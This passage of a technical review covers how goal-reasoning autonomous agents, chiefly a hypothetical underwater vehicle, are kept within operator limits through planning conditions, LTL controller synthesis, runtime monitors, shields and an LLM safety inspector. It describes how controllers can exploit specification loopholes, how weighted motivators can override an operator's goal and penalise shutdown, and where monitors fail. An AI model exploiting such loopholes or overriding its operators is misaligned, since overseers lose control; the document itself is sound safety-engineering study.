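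A plan satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if none of its actions makes $C$ false. Let $W_0$ describe the world before the plan, $W_j$ the world after action $j$, and $\theta$ a way of filling in the variables in $C$. For every $j$ and every $\theta$:

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the description on its left entails the statement on its right. If $C$ is "file $f$ exists or has a copy on tape", the agent may not delete any file that has no copy on tape.

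A dont-disturb condition differs from an invariant because the agent must preserve only what was true at the start. If some of a user's private files are already readable by others, the agent needn't protect them, but it mustn't expose more. Any set of dont-disturb conditions is therefore consistent, so designers don't have to check for contradictions. The drawback is that an underwater vehicle launched inside a forbidden zone could leave the zone and later re-enter it without breaking the condition.

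The planner checks each effect of an action before adding the action to a plan. If the effect could break a condition, it has four options:

1. Disavow the threat, if the effect was already true at the start and the action therefore changes nothing.
2. Confront it, if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, by making sure that those circumstances don't hold. If surfacing reveals the vehicle only when a ship is near, the vehicle can move away first.
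3. Evade it by making the effect harmless, for example by copying a file to tape before deleting it.
4. Refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Each check is quick, since its time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraints. The whole search may still take much longer, because the planner may have to explore many possibilities before it finds a safe plan, or may never stop.

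Restore($C$) is weaker. The agent may make $C$ false while it works but has to make it true again by the end, unless the goal $G$ itself requires otherwise:

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } (W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta)$$

Here $W_n$ is the world after the last action. An agent that decompresses old mail files to search them should then compress them again. Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the user's commands and restore below them. Their agent would refuse to free disk space if that meant deleting valuable files, but it would leave a file uncompressed if the command could not succeed otherwise.

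Goal reasoning complicates both conditions, because Weld and Etzioni measure change from when a user gives a command. Suppose the underwater vehicle drops a marker during its survey and then gives itself the goal of retreating. If the new goal resets the starting point, the marker counts as part of the starting state, and the agent no longer has to pick it up. If a self-chosen goal also counts as $G$, the agent could leave any mess that goal requires. Designers can avoid both problems by measuring from the operator's last command and counting only the operator's goals as $G$.

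The planner handles restore conditions in two phases, first finding a plan for the goal and then adding actions to clean up, giving up on any cleanup that proves impossible. This can fail if the first phase picks an action with permanent effects when a cleaner one was available. Weld and Etzioni didn't meet this problem in the cases they investigated, where most actions were reversible. It seems more likely at sea, where a vehicle that drops a weight to surface quickly may never recover it.

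Partial satisfaction planning, from later planning research, offers a way to handle such trade-offs. A valid plan must achieve every hard goal but may skip soft ones, and the planner seeks the plan with the highest net benefit, meaning the utility of the achieved goals minus the cost of the actions. Floyd, Roberts and Aha use this method for goal selection in *Hybrid Goal Selection and Planning in a Goal Reasoning Agent*. A designer could make each restore condition a soft goal, so that the planner would account for the mess when choosing how to reach the main goal. Someone would then have to assign a value to each kind of mess. Dont-disturb conditions should stay outside this calculation, since otherwise a sufficiently valuable goal could justify deleting the files.

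Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent knows the complete state of the world, that its actions have predictable effects and that nothing else causes change. None of this is true of an underwater vehicle. Paredes and Ruml (2017), in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, use a planner that handles hidden facts by sampling possible worlds, finding the best plan in each and choosing the action with the best average result. A designer could check dont-disturb conditions in every sampled world, but the agent would still miss any hazard that appeared in none of them. With ten samples, it would miss a hazard present in 5% of possible worlds about 60% of the time.

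### When no option satisfies every limit

In Weld and Etzioni's static world, an agent can satisfy all its dont-disturb conditions by doing nothing. Real operators also impose duties, which doing nothing may violate. Suppose the underwater vehicle must keep enough charge to return and must stay out of a shipping lane. If an unexpected current leaves it with only enough charge to return through the lane, it has to break one of these rules.

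Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, analyse conflicts between an agent's rules that nobody anticipated. Engineers can often find conflicts before deployment when the rules contradict each other as written or appeal to values with no common measure. Jones and colleagues concentrate on conflicts that arise from the situation. Two required actions may compete for time, space or another resource, or satisfying one rule may make another impossible to satisfy. The agent may also know too little to tell which actions comply.

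They outline a five-step process:

1. Recognise that the conflict is new, before acting on an existing policy.
2. Work out what type of conflict it is.
3. Decide what further information about the situation might be relevant.
4. Propose courses of action, evaluate them and select one.
5. Carry it out while monitoring whether it resolves the conflict.

Jones and colleagues derive the knowledge these steps need from simulated scenarios in which an agent commands an unmanned surface ship. In the first, the ship has urgent orders to return to base. When it is 20 nautical miles from port, the agent learns that a sailor fell overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. The ship has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles and still reach port, not counting fuel for the search. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated cases with policies that weigh the value of a rescue against the value of returning.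 A well-tuned policy seemed to balance the two, but it sometimes abandoned a sailor the ship had already spotted. People generally treat rescue as a duty once they have seen the person. A policy that never abandoned a spotted sailor performed nearly as well on both measures. The agent therefore needs *expressive preferences*, which can depend on details such as whether the ship has seen the sailor.

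In the next scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the agent can reach only one in time. It has the same duty to each ship, so ranking its duties doesn't help it choose. Across 1,000 runs, the agent did better when it combined ransom value with the chance of arriving in time than when it went to the nearest ship or the one with the highest ransom value. To choose this way, it needs knowledge of *constraints and frames*, which lets it treat a duty to protect every ship as a quantity to maximise.

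In a variation, the agent learns from a command memo that more merchant ships now carry water cannons. If it ignores the memo, it protects ships that could have defended themselves and leaves others exposed. The agent needs a *dynamic situation model* that it can update, and a way to judge *information quality*, because it should trust a command memo more than a random social media post.

Jones and colleagues describe another scenario, for which they give no results, in which a pirate attack happens while an unidentified object is drifting in the shipping lane. The ship goes to the attack and sends its aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon. To find this solution, it needs to know about *action affordances*, here that a drone meant for tracking lifeboats can also mark other objects. It also needs to recognise the *conflict structure*, here a shortage of time, and to judge *mitigation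 utility*, whether an option will help to resolve the conflict.

Jones and colleagues think goal reasoning could be a good starting point for building such an agent. They credit the work in Aha's survey with covering how an agent updates its picture of the situation and assesses information, but not how it recognises types of conflict. They also found no goal-reasoning system that reinterprets its constraints. They derived their requirements by analysing scenarios they designed. They didn't study what people would decide, and they assumed that the agent already had the relevant knowledge, which may be the hardest part. The scenarios show convincingly that each kind of knowledge can matter, but don't show that an agent with all seven kinds would behave well.

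Letting an agent reinterpret constraints is also risky, because an agent that can weigh an order against its other aims can decide to disobey it. For the underwater vehicle, it would be safer for the operator to specify in advance which limits the agent may relax and in what order, and to let it reason only about those. If the remaining limits still conflict, the vehicle should switch to a prepared contingency behaviour, such as surfacing and calling for recovery.

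### Hand-written rules

Once designers have fixed the limits, the agent still needs a way to choose among the goals that remain. One of the earliest goal-driven autonomy agents, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), uses rules written by experts. Molineaux and colleagues introduced it in 2010 in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* and tested it in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that the US Navy uses to train officers in anti-submarine warfare. Powell, Molineaux and Aha explain in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (2011) that each rule describes a situation, the goal to form in it and the goal's relative importance. For example, signs of a storm might lead to the goal of sheltering a ship. The underwater vehicle's retreat rule works the same way.

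An operator can read such rules before launch and predict their effects, which makes them the easiest method to check. But when no rule matches, the agent forms no new goal. The experts also choose the importance values, and a mistake in those values can be hard to notice until two goals compete.

Klenk, Molineaux and Aha later found that, in the Navy simulator and a strategy game, planning with a goal reasoner worked better than planning once or replanning for the original goal. Paredes and Ruml, among others, object that planning needs no separate mechanism for goals. They built a small grid world in which an agent gains 50 points for each delivery of food, loses 1 point for each move and loses 10 for meeting an enemy. In one run, their planner discovered a closer food source and switched to it. In one of ten instances with a hidden enemy, it moved a defender along with the harvester before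 the enemy had appeared. These tests were small, but they show that an agent can display some of the same behaviour without a rule for forming new goals.

The objection affects how designers impose limits. Paredes and Ruml's agent never adopts "escort the harvester" as a goal. It sends the defender because that action increases its expected score. A list of permitted goals would therefore have nothing to filter, and designers would have to rely on invariants and side-effect conditions, which apply to states and actions regardless of what produced them.

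### Motivators

Researchers at the Naval Research Laboratory extended ARTUE to choose goals in situations for which nobody had written a rule. The extended version, Motivated ARTUE (M-ARTUE), has three general motivators. The social motivator favours goals given by operators or teammates. The opportunity motivator favours gathering and conserving resources and keeping many actions available. The exploration motivator favours states that the agent hasn't visited.

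For each motivator $m$, the agent calculates an urgency $u_m(s_c)$ from the current state $s_c$. Social urgency rises as time passes without the agent achieving an operator's goal. Opportunity urgency rises as the agent uses up resources or loses options, and exploration urgency starts high and falls. The agent also plans for each candidate goal $g$ and calculates a fitness $f_m(X_g)$ from the sequence of states $X_g$ that it expects to pass through. The overall score is the sum over motivators:

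$$F(g) = \sum_m u_m(s_c)\, f_m(X_g)$$

Suppose the underwater vehicle has used much of its battery and has urgencies of 0.4 (social), 0.9 (opportunity) and 0.1 (exploration). These numbers, like those that follow, are invented. The operator's survey has fitness 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5, while surfacing and drifting with the motor off has fitness 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1:

$$F(\text{survey}) = 0.4 \times 1.0 + 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.63$$

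$$F(\text{drift}) = 0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.86$$

The vehicle abandons the survey and drifts, even though the survey fully satisfies the social motivator. With the other numbers unchanged, the vehicle would choose the survey only if social urgency rose above about 0.66. Social urgency will rise as the vehicle drifts, so the vehicle may eventually go back to work after a delay that the operator didn't choose.

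If the designers filter the goals by permission before scoring them, and drifting isn't permitted, the survey has the highest score, 0.63. The filter also saves computation because the agent doesn't have to plan for forbidden goals. Including permission as a term in the sum would be a much weaker safeguard, since a high enough opportunity score could outweigh it, just as opportunity outweighed the operator's wishes here.

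However, the filter can exclude useful goals. The high opportunity urgency may reflect a real shortage of power, in which case drifting could have been the right choice and the survey might leave the vehicle stranded. The battery invariant protects against this danger, but the filter also excludes other useful goals that nobody thought to list. It also doesn't change what the agent values. If returning to the launch point is permitted with fitness 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, it scores 0.81, which is also higher than the survey's score. The vehicle would then return early to save power unless the designers had attached a condition, such as the one in the table above, that allows an early return only in stated circumstances.

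M-ARTUE's designers deliberately built in the drive for resources that Omohundro warned about. That drive is useful in a rover that needs power to keep working. But a switched-off agent can't take any actions, so a plan that ended in shutdown would tend to score badly on the opportunity motivator. This is another reason to keep the stop command out of the ranking.

The researchers tested M-ARTUE in a simulated Mars environment, where it had to steer up to three rovers around hazards to their destinations within a fixed number of actions. At all three levels of difficulty, it performed about as well as ARTUE, without anyone writing goal-selection rules for that environment. These results are good evidence that motivators can save engineering work, but they provide little evidence of how often motivators would lead an agent to goals that an operator would reject. Jones and colleagues note that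 goal-reasoning research has left trustworthy motivators to future work.

### A supervisor's partly stated preferences

Floyd and colleagues replace the agent's general motivators with an estimate of what its supervisor wants. They label each type of goal with its expected effect on several factors, using 1 for a benefit, −1 for harm and 0 for no effect. The supervisor gives each factor a weight between 0 and 1 but may leave some out, either because they seem irrelevant or because the supervisor has never thought about them. The agent estimates the utility of a goal as

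$$U = C_1 f_1 p_1 + \ldots + C_n f_n p_n$$

where $f_i$ is the effect on factor $i$, $p_i$ the stated preference and $C_i$ a constant.

By default, the supervisor's goals are hard and the agent's own goals are soft. The agent ignores soft goals whose estimated utility is zero or less and passes the rest to a partial satisfaction planner, which selects those worth the cost of the actions needed to achieve them. In this system, the underwater vehicle couldn't abandon the survey to save power, because any valid plan would have to complete the survey.

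To test the method, Floyd and colleagues gave an agent an initial destination on a simulated map. The agent could receive up to four preferences (about time, its own safety, information and helping people in distress), each rounded to low, medium or high. Eight random events then gave it possible new goals, such as disposing of a dangerous device or talking to someone with useful information. The researchers ran 25 experiments of 1,000 trials each and scored each agent by the supervisor's true preferences, with penalties for each action and for failing to reach the destination.

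The combined method had a mean score of 30,693, significantly better than each alternative. An agent that selected only goals with high estimated utility before planning scored 4,136, because it passed up goals of moderate value that took little effort to achieve. An agent that treated every goal as compulsory scored 2,375, because sometimes no plan could achieve them all. An agent that pursued only the initial destination scored −3,442.

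The test favoured the method because the scoring used the same kind of formula as the agent's own estimate. The agent could therefore be wrong about the supervisor's weights but not about which factors mattered. The weights also can't prohibit anything outright, because a large enough benefit can always outweigh a harm.

How the agent treats unstated preferences can decide whether the underwater vehicle inspects a passing vessel. Suppose inspection takes time, gains information and makes the vehicle easier to notice. The operator's true weights are 0.3 for time, 0.6 for information and 0.9 for staying unnoticed, and all the constants are 1. The true utility is $-0.3 + 0.6 - 0.9 = -0.6$. If the operator doesn't mention staying unnoticed and the agent ignores that factor, the estimate becomes $+0.3$ and the agent adds the goal. If the agent instead gives that factor a weight of 0.5, the estimate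 is $-0.2$ and the agent doesn't add the goal.

If operators haven't stated how much a factor matters, a cautious agent could assume that it matters fully when a goal would harm it and not at all when a goal would help it. But every optional goal in Floyd and colleagues' test took time, so a cautious agent given no preferences would pursue none of them. Its designers could reduce this problem by requiring operators to state a preference for every factor that the mission could harm.

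Wilson and Aha take a related approach for several underwater vehicles, choosing whole sequences of goals in which some goals must come before others. In their experiment, some optimisation methods could trade lower preference costs against higher rewards in real time. Choosing a whole sequence could correct the short-sightedness of their earlier agent, but the result still depends on how well the preference costs represent what the operator wants.

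### Learning from an expert or trainer

Powell and colleagues instead let the agent learn its selection rules from an expert's answers. Their agent, T-ARTUE (Trainable ARTUE), stores cases, each linking a situation, a discrepancy and its explanation to the goal to pursue and that goal's importance. When it meets a new discrepancy, it retrieves the most similar case. The less similar that case is, the more likely the agent is to ask the expert for a goal. It can also propose general rules for the expert to confirm, and the expert can criticise its choices after a trial.

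T-ARTUE trained for 30 trials in each of two TAO Sandbox scenarios, with a program playing the expert. This was repeated ten times with different random conditions. T-ARTUE reached 90% of the performance of ARTUE with its hand-written rules after 5 trials in a submarine hunt and after 15 in a scenario with a storm and an iceberg. It asked an average of 26.9 questions in the submarine hunt and 11.2 in the iceberg scenario, where 90% of them came in the first ten trials.

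In these results, the expert criticised every mistake. When Powell and colleagues reduced the chance of criticism to 60% or 20%, the agent learned more slowly but eventually reached similar levels. Without any criticism, it sometimes failed catastrophically, because its own questions couldn't correct a wrong assumption it had made early on. Asking when uncertain therefore doesn't protect against mistakes the agent is confident about. A case holds 40 to 70 facts, of which usually only one to five matter, so two situations can look very similar and still require different goals. For example, an agent that has learned to resume its cargo delivery after a storm may carry on past a ship asking for help.

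In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024), a human trainer corrects the agent during a simulation. Ripple-down rules start with a default, such as "do nothing", to which the trainer adds exceptions. When the trainer disagrees with a choice, the program shows the current situation beside an earlier one in which the rule was right. The trainer picks the difference that matters, and this becomes the condition of a new rule. For instance, if the agent does nothing when someone is buried, the trainer can add an exception for buried people. One set of rules controls which goals the agent forms, and another controls their priority. Trainers often notice mistakes late, so the program lets them rewind the simulation to the moment the agent made the choice.

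The method was tested in a simulator of rescue services after an earthquake. The system created 99 goals on a small test map and 1,305 on a map of Kobe with 200 civilians and 90 rescue agents. On the Kobe map, the trainer added a rule to clear blocked roads where civilians were trapped. The combined rules then worked without further correction on a map of Montreal, with 1,380 goals. The system took one to ten seconds to respond, but the simulator's competition rules allow only one.

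Brameld and colleagues report that the system successfully assigned goals and carried out commands, but they don't say how many people were rescued or compare the system with other methods. The Montreal result shows that the rules transferred to a new city, though the type of disaster was the same. A correction can also easily be too broad. For example, the rule for buried people doesn't check whether they are alive, although the system records this, so it would send rescuers to dig out the dead as well until a trainer noticed the problem.

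The main safety advantage over T-ARTUE is that each ripple-down rule is readable and is stored with the case that led to it. If the underwater vehicle made a strange choice, an engineer could find the rule responsible and see why the trainer had added it. Both methods need an available trainer, so the vehicle would have to do most of its learning in simulation or during supervised dives.

Training could also add goals that the operator never meant to permit. T-ARTUE's expert may answer a question with any goal the planner accepts. Someone training the underwater vehicle in an exercise where all the vessels are friendly might teach it to approach every vessel. The designers should therefore keep the list of permitted goals separate from the learned rules and let only the operator change it. The vehicle might still propose to inspect a hostile vessel, but it couldn't adopt that goal without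 asking.

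## Keeping the pursuit of a chosen goal within limits

An underwater vehicle that adopts only permitted goals can still leave its operating area or drain its battery while pursuing one of them. Planning conditions such as dont-disturb reduce this danger, but the agent changes its plans as well as its goals, and either change could introduce a mistake. One alternative is to separate the goal reasoner from the program that controls the vehicle, and to build the limits into the controller. The goal reasoner can then change goals freely, because every command still goes through the same controller.

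### The Situated Decision Process

Aha's group used this design in the Situated Decision Process (SDP), which coordinates teams of air and ground vehicles in disaster relief. Aha describes how a command travels through the system:

1. The operator enters goals and constraints. The mission manager selects a goal, using a network of goals that an expert supplied in advance. Following the goal lifecycle, it generates plans, commits to one and turns it into a schedule for the team.
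2. The coordination manager interprets the schedule and passes the commands that apply to a team executive, which assigns them to individual vehicles.
3. Each vehicle feeds its command into a finite-state controller. This is a machine with a fixed set of states, which switches between behaviours according to the command and the sensor readings.

A synthesis manager automatically generates the controllers from a specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of states. The specification comes from a template that sets out where each behaviour may run and which observations should make the vehicle switch. The group calls this a play-calling architecture, in which the mission manager can call any play from a fixed playbook at any time but can't create new ones.

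The template also includes health sensors, which are conditions, such as having enough fuel to reach the goal, that must hold before a vehicle may pursue its command. If a condition fails, the controller activates a contingency behaviour that either makes the vehicle safe, for example by landing an aircraft, or fixes the problem, for example by returning it to base to refuel. These checks work the same way whatever goal the mission manager has chosen.

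A contingency behaviour only helps if the agent can still carry it out. An underwater vehicle can't respond to a low battery by going home if it no longer has the charge to get there, so designers would need a further fallback, such as surfacing and calling for recovery. Health sensors also have to measure the right thing. When the group's underwater vehicle strayed from its path and its low-level software didn't report it, a battery check would not have detected the problem.

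According to *Goal Reasoning and Trusted Autonomy* (Johnson, Floyd and colleagues, 2018), the controller will activate behaviours that pursue the commanded goal whenever the state it observes allows this. This guarantee covers only which behaviour is running. A strong current can still hold a vehicle in place while it runs its survey behaviour perfectly.

### A specification for the underwater vehicle

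LTL adds a few operators to ordinary logic. $X\,p$ means that $p$ is true at the next step, $G\,p$ that it is true at every step from now on, and $F\,p$ that it is true now or at some later step. The combination $GF\,p$ means that $p$ is true infinitely often.

The SDP's specifications have the form $\varphi_e \rightarrow \varphi_s$: if the assumptions about the environment hold, so do the guarantees about the system. Each side has the same three parts:

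$$\varphi_e = \varphi_i^e \wedge \varphi_t^e \wedge \varphi_g^e \qquad \varphi_s = \varphi_i^s \wedge \varphi_t^s \wedge \varphi_g^s$$

The part marked $i$ describes the initial state, $t$ restricts what can happen from one step to the next, and $g$ lists conditions that must hold infinitely often. Real missions end, but "infinitely often" is a convenient way to require that the vehicle never permanently abandons a task.

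The underwater vehicle doesn't use the SDP, but a small invented specification shows how the method would apply. The controller receives three readings: *low* (the battery is low), *edge* (the vehicle is near the boundary of its operating area) and *out* (it has crossed the boundary). At each step it chooses either *survey* or *return*, which heads for the launch point inside the area. The assumptions are:

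$$\varphi_i^e = \neg low \wedge \neg edge \wedge \neg out$$

$$\varphi_t^e = G(X\,out \rightarrow (edge \wedge survey))$$

$$\varphi_g^e = GF(\neg low \wedge \neg edge)$$

The vehicle starts inside the area with a charged battery. It can cross the boundary only if it was surveying near the edge one step earlier. It also keeps getting back to a state in which it has enough charge and is away from the edge, which assumes that somebody recharges it at the launch point. The guarantees are:

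$$\varphi_i^s = survey$$

$$\varphi_t^s = G(\neg out \wedge (low \rightarrow return))$$

$$\varphi_g^s = GF\,survey$$

The vehicle starts by surveying, never leaves the area, returns whenever the battery is low and never abandons the survey for good. One possible run looks like this:

| Step | Low | Edge | Out | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | No | Survey |
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Return |
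| 2 | No | No | No | Survey |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Return |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Return |
| 5 | No | No | No | Survey |

The specification contains no instruction for what to do near the edge. The synthesis algorithm works out that the vehicle has to turn back at step 1, because surveying there could take it outside. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks the next readings and the controller responds with a behaviour. It then looks for a controller strategy that keeps every guarantee for any readings the assumptions allow. In his 2006 talk *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, Pnueli asked why anyone should verify a program afterwards if a computer can generate one that is correct by construction.

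If there is no winning strategy, the designers find out before launch. For example, without the assumption about crossing the boundary, the vehicle could end up outside at any moment, so no controller could guarantee that it stays inside. The designers can often make such a specification achievable by assuming more about the environment, but each added assumption could be false at sea.

### When an assumption is false

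In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the vehicle correctly turns for home at step 1, but a current carries it over the boundary anyway. The vehicle was not surveying, so the assumption about crossing the boundary is false. The whole specification is then true whatever the vehicle does next, even if its controller makes it survey until the battery is flat.

This gap also exists in the synthesis method. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) developed the algorithm for specifications of this type in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*. In their construction, the controller can output anything once the environment makes a move that the assumptions rule out. Their stricter reading of the implication requires the controller to obey its step-by-step rules as long as the environment has obeyed its own. This prevents the controller from breaking a rule early because an assumption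 will fail later, but it offers no protection after the failure.

A controller can also satisfy a specification by making one of its assumptions false. Suppose the battery recharges only at the launch point, and the designers assume that it will be charged infinitely often. They forbid surveying on a low battery but forget to require a return. Once the battery is low, the controller could let the vehicle drift forever. The battery would then never recharge, so the assumption would be false and the controller would no longer have to keep surveying. The algorithm explicitly allows the controller to prevent a recurring assumption from coming true in this way. The rule $low \rightarrow return$ closes this loophole in the example above, but loopholes in a larger specification may be much harder to find.

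Designers can reduce both risks by checking the assumptions during the mission. If the vehicle is outside the area when it shouldn't be, a separate program could take over and bring it to the surface. That program has to work without the assumption that has just failed, so it can't simply be another part of the same synthesised controller.

### What synthesis costs

Synthesis from a general LTL specification can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the specification's length, which led many engineers to regard it as hopeless. Bloem and colleagues restrict the form of the specification and get a much lower bound of $O(mnN^2)$ symbolic steps, where $m$ is the number of recurring assumptions, $n$ the number of recurring goals and $N$ the number of possible states. Each symbolic step handles a whole set of states at once.

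The bound on synthesis is linear in the number of goals and quadratic in the number of states, although Aha cites this work as showing that synthesis is quadratic in the number of goals. The difference matters when designers decide what to simplify. The vehicle's specification has four yes-or-no variables, so it has $2^4 = 16$ states and a bound of 256 steps, ignoring constant factors. A second recurring goal that uses the same variables would only double the bound. But a single controller for two such vehicles would have eight variables and 256 states, and with two assumptions and two goals the bound would be 262,144 steps. For five vehicles it would be about $2.7 \times 10^{13}$.

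Aha therefore still seems right that synthesis is, in practice, intractable for large teams. His group assigns missions to vehicles before synthesis, so that each specification stays small. But the synthesised controllers then guarantee nothing about how the vehicles interact, unless the designers write those interactions into the assumptions.

Bloem and colleagues demonstrated the method on hardware, including a controller that decides which component may use a shared data bus. They describe the controller's specification as a realistic industrial one of modest size. The demonstration is good evidence that the algorithm can handle real specifications, at least for circuits.

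### Tracking progress with GRIM

A vehicle can obey every rule in its controller and still make too little progress to finish. In the SDP, the mission manager is responsible for detecting this. GRIM, a version of the SDP, does so by comparing how much of the search pattern remains with two lines, one for the progress the plan predicts and one for the worst progress it allows.

Suppose an underwater vehicle has to cover 40 kilometres of search pattern within 15 hours. Its expected speed is 4 kilometres an hour, and the worst case is 3. The vehicle travels at the expected speed for four hours, and then a current slows it to 2 kilometres an hour. After eight hours it has 16 kilometres left, which matches the worst case, so GRIM evaluates the goal. At its present speed the vehicle would need 16 hours in total, one hour over the limit. GRIM can re-expand the goal and commit to a plan that sends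 a second vehicle.

If the current had slowed the vehicle only to 2.5 kilometres an hour, it would still have had 4 kilometres left at the worst-case time of 12 hours. It could have finished in 13.6 hours, so GRIM could have repaired the plan by lowering the expected speed. GRIM would have dropped the goal if the deadline had passed with the search unfinished.

The position of the worst-case line determines how much time is left for a remedy. In the example with the slower vehicle, the search would still finish on time if a second vehicle of the same speed arrived within six hours. If the designers had drawn the worst-case line to end exactly at the deadline, GRIM would have evaluated the goal only after 12 hours, and the second vehicle would have had to arrive within two hours. A tighter line would give earlier warnings but would also interrupt plans that were going to succeed.

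To find out whether these responses help, the group ran an ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a system and measure the effect. They tested GRIM's strategies for resolving problems, such as repair and re-expansion, in simulated disaster-relief missions. Aha reports that the strategies improved performance and let GRIM complete more goals under uncertain and changing conditions. Neither he nor Johnson and colleagues give the size of the improvement, so it's hard to know how much added complexity it justifies. The study measured how well GRIM completed its goals, but not whether those goals were safe to pursue.

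GRIM's measure of progress has a more serious weakness for safety, because the length of the remaining pattern falls as a vehicle moves, whether or not its sensors are working. An underwater vehicle with a broken sonar could therefore complete a mine survey on schedule without having scanned for any mines. Aha suggests tracking the area the sensors have covered instead. That would be better, provided the vehicle can detect when a sensor has stopped working.

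### Monitors, fallback controllers and shields

Designers can't always synthesise the whole controller, because they may have bought it from another company or trained it by trial and error. They can still add a runtime monitor, which watches the vehicle and reports or intervenes when it's about to break a rule.

The kind of rule determines what a monitor can detect. Bloem and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which say that something good eventually happens. A vehicle breaks a safety property, such as staying inside its area, at a definite moment, so a monitor can detect it. No monitor can detect that a vehicle has broken the rule "eventually return", because the vehicle might still return later, so designers have to turn that rule into a deadline.

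A monitor also has to act early enough. Suppose the vehicle moves towards the boundary at 2 metres per second, a current adds another 0.5, and turning takes 20 seconds. The vehicle could travel 50 metres before it has turned, so the monitor must intervene at least that far from the boundary. If the designers underestimate the current, the vehicle will still cross the boundary.

In a common arrangement called a Simplex architecture, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers trust. An underwater vehicle might normally use a learned controller that saves power by using the currents, with a fallback that heads straight home at a fixed speed. If the learned controller can get home on 15% of the battery and the fallback needs 20%, the monitor has to switch before the charge drops below 20%. Engineers then have to verify only the fallback and the switching rule, which is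 far easier than verifying a neural network. But the vehicle gives up some range, and a false alarm can end a good mission.

A shield overrides individual actions but leaves the main controller in charge. If the learned controller proposes a heading that could lead into a shipping lane, the shield substitutes a safe one. The shield must look beyond the next position and also block any heading after which no safe heading would remain. Finding those headings means solving much the same kind of game as in synthesis. Designers need to specify only the safety rules for the shield, not the whole task, and the learned controller can still choose among the safe actions. A shield still depends on assumptions about currents and other vessels, and it fails in the same way when they are false.

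For the underwater vehicle, the shield should check the final commands from the motion controller, IvP Helm. Aha explains that IvP Helm chooses its commands by optimising over the objective functions of all the active behaviours. If staying out of the shipping lane were just one of those functions, the others might outweigh it.

A monitor or shield also needs to notify the goal reasoner when it intervenes. Otherwise, if a ship is anchored across the last line of the survey, a shield could block every attempt to reach that line while the goal reasoner kept sending the vehicle back. The goal reasoner should treat each intervention as a discrepancy, so that the agent can defer the goal or ask for help.

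### Enforcing rules on language-model agents

Language-model agents need a different kind of check, because people usually write these agents' rules in ordinary language. *TrustAgent* (Hua, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model as a safety inspector. At each step, a search program retrieves the five regulations that seem most relevant. The inspector checks whether each one applies and whether the proposed action would break it. If the action would break a regulation, the inspector explains the violation and the agent tries again. The system stops if the agent keeps making exactly the same mistake.

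TrustAgent also adds the retrieved rules to the agent's prompt before it plans each step, and it can train the agent on the rules and on the inspector's past criticisms. Hua and colleagues tested the system on 70 tasks in housekeeping, finance, medicine, food and chemistry. Without the safety measures, agents based on GPT-4 were the safest, with an average score of about 2 out of 3, which means a possible mild risk. Hua and colleagues report that their measures made agents safer and more helpful.

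The design of the test weakens this result. GPT-4 acted as the inspector, simulated the tools and graded the outcomes, so it could have missed the same danger in all three roles. The agents also used models released in 2023, which are much less capable than today's, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The more lasting problem is that the inspector can't guarantee safety as a proof could. It can misjudge an action, and it doesn't receive relevant rules that the search fails to retrieve.

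An ordinary program can more reliably enforce a rule that has an exact definition. The program can check each request before it reaches a tool and refuse, for instance, any payment above a fixed limit. This works best when the program controls access to the resource itself. A program that scans the agent's text for deletion commands will miss a script the agent writes to delete the same files, but an account without permission to delete them will block both the commands and the script. Rules such as "don't give dangerous medical advice" have no exact definition, so a model or person still has to judge whether the agent is following them.

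### The limits leave the choice of goal open

None of these limits stops the operator losing the survey if the underwater vehicle retreats from a harmless boat that has switched on its sonar. The vehicle carries out the retreat correctly. The synthesised controller keeps it inside its area, the battery monitor detects no problem, and the shield steers it safely around the shipping lane. GRIM could also show that the retreat is on schedule.

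## Working with human teammates and setting the right level of trust

An operator who knew the boat was harmless could send the underwater vehicle straight back to its survey. But the operator would first have to learn that the vehicle had retreated and why, then decide whether to overrule it.

In 2018, Matthew Molineaux and colleagues described the simplest human-agent team, which has one human supervisor and one agent. The agent forms some goals itself and receives others from the supervisor. In a larger team, the agent must also work out each teammate's goals, choose its own goals to fit them, and show its teammates what it is doing and why. If it ignores their goals, it may never help anyone or make more work for everyone else.

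### Working out what teammates are doing

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated ground vehicle that accompanies a squad of soldiers and carries their supplies. Soldiers under mortar fire can't be expected to stop and enter a new goal into a computer. Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues (2015), in *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member*, therefore designed the agent to infer the squad's goals from what it observes and overhears. Its reasoning cycle has five steps:

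1. A language interpreter turns speech into facts. From the words "man down", it derives that somebody on the agent's own team is injured.
2. An explanation generator looks for actions and events that would account for these facts and the agent's other observations. If something doesn't fit the current explanation, the generator can add or remove an event, settle the order of two events, identify an unknown person, or assume that a fact was true from the start.
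3. A plan recogniser compares the teammates' inferred actions with a library of known plans and returns the goal of the closest match. It tolerates some missing, mislabelled or superfluous actions.
4. A goal selector chooses a goal for the agent that fits the goals of its teammates.
5. A planner works out how to achieve that goal.

Suppose the squad is on patrol when the soldiers suddenly turn and hurry back the way they came. The vehicle hasn't detected an enemy, but the soldiers' movements now match a retreat better than a patrol, so the agent infers that they have seen a threat. It drops the patrol and retreats with them without needing an order.

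Soldiers also hurry back for other reasons. If they were running to help a wounded colleague behind them, their first few movements might look the same. The vehicle could then adopt the wrong goal, plan perfectly for it, and drive past the casualty to safety with the squad's supplies.

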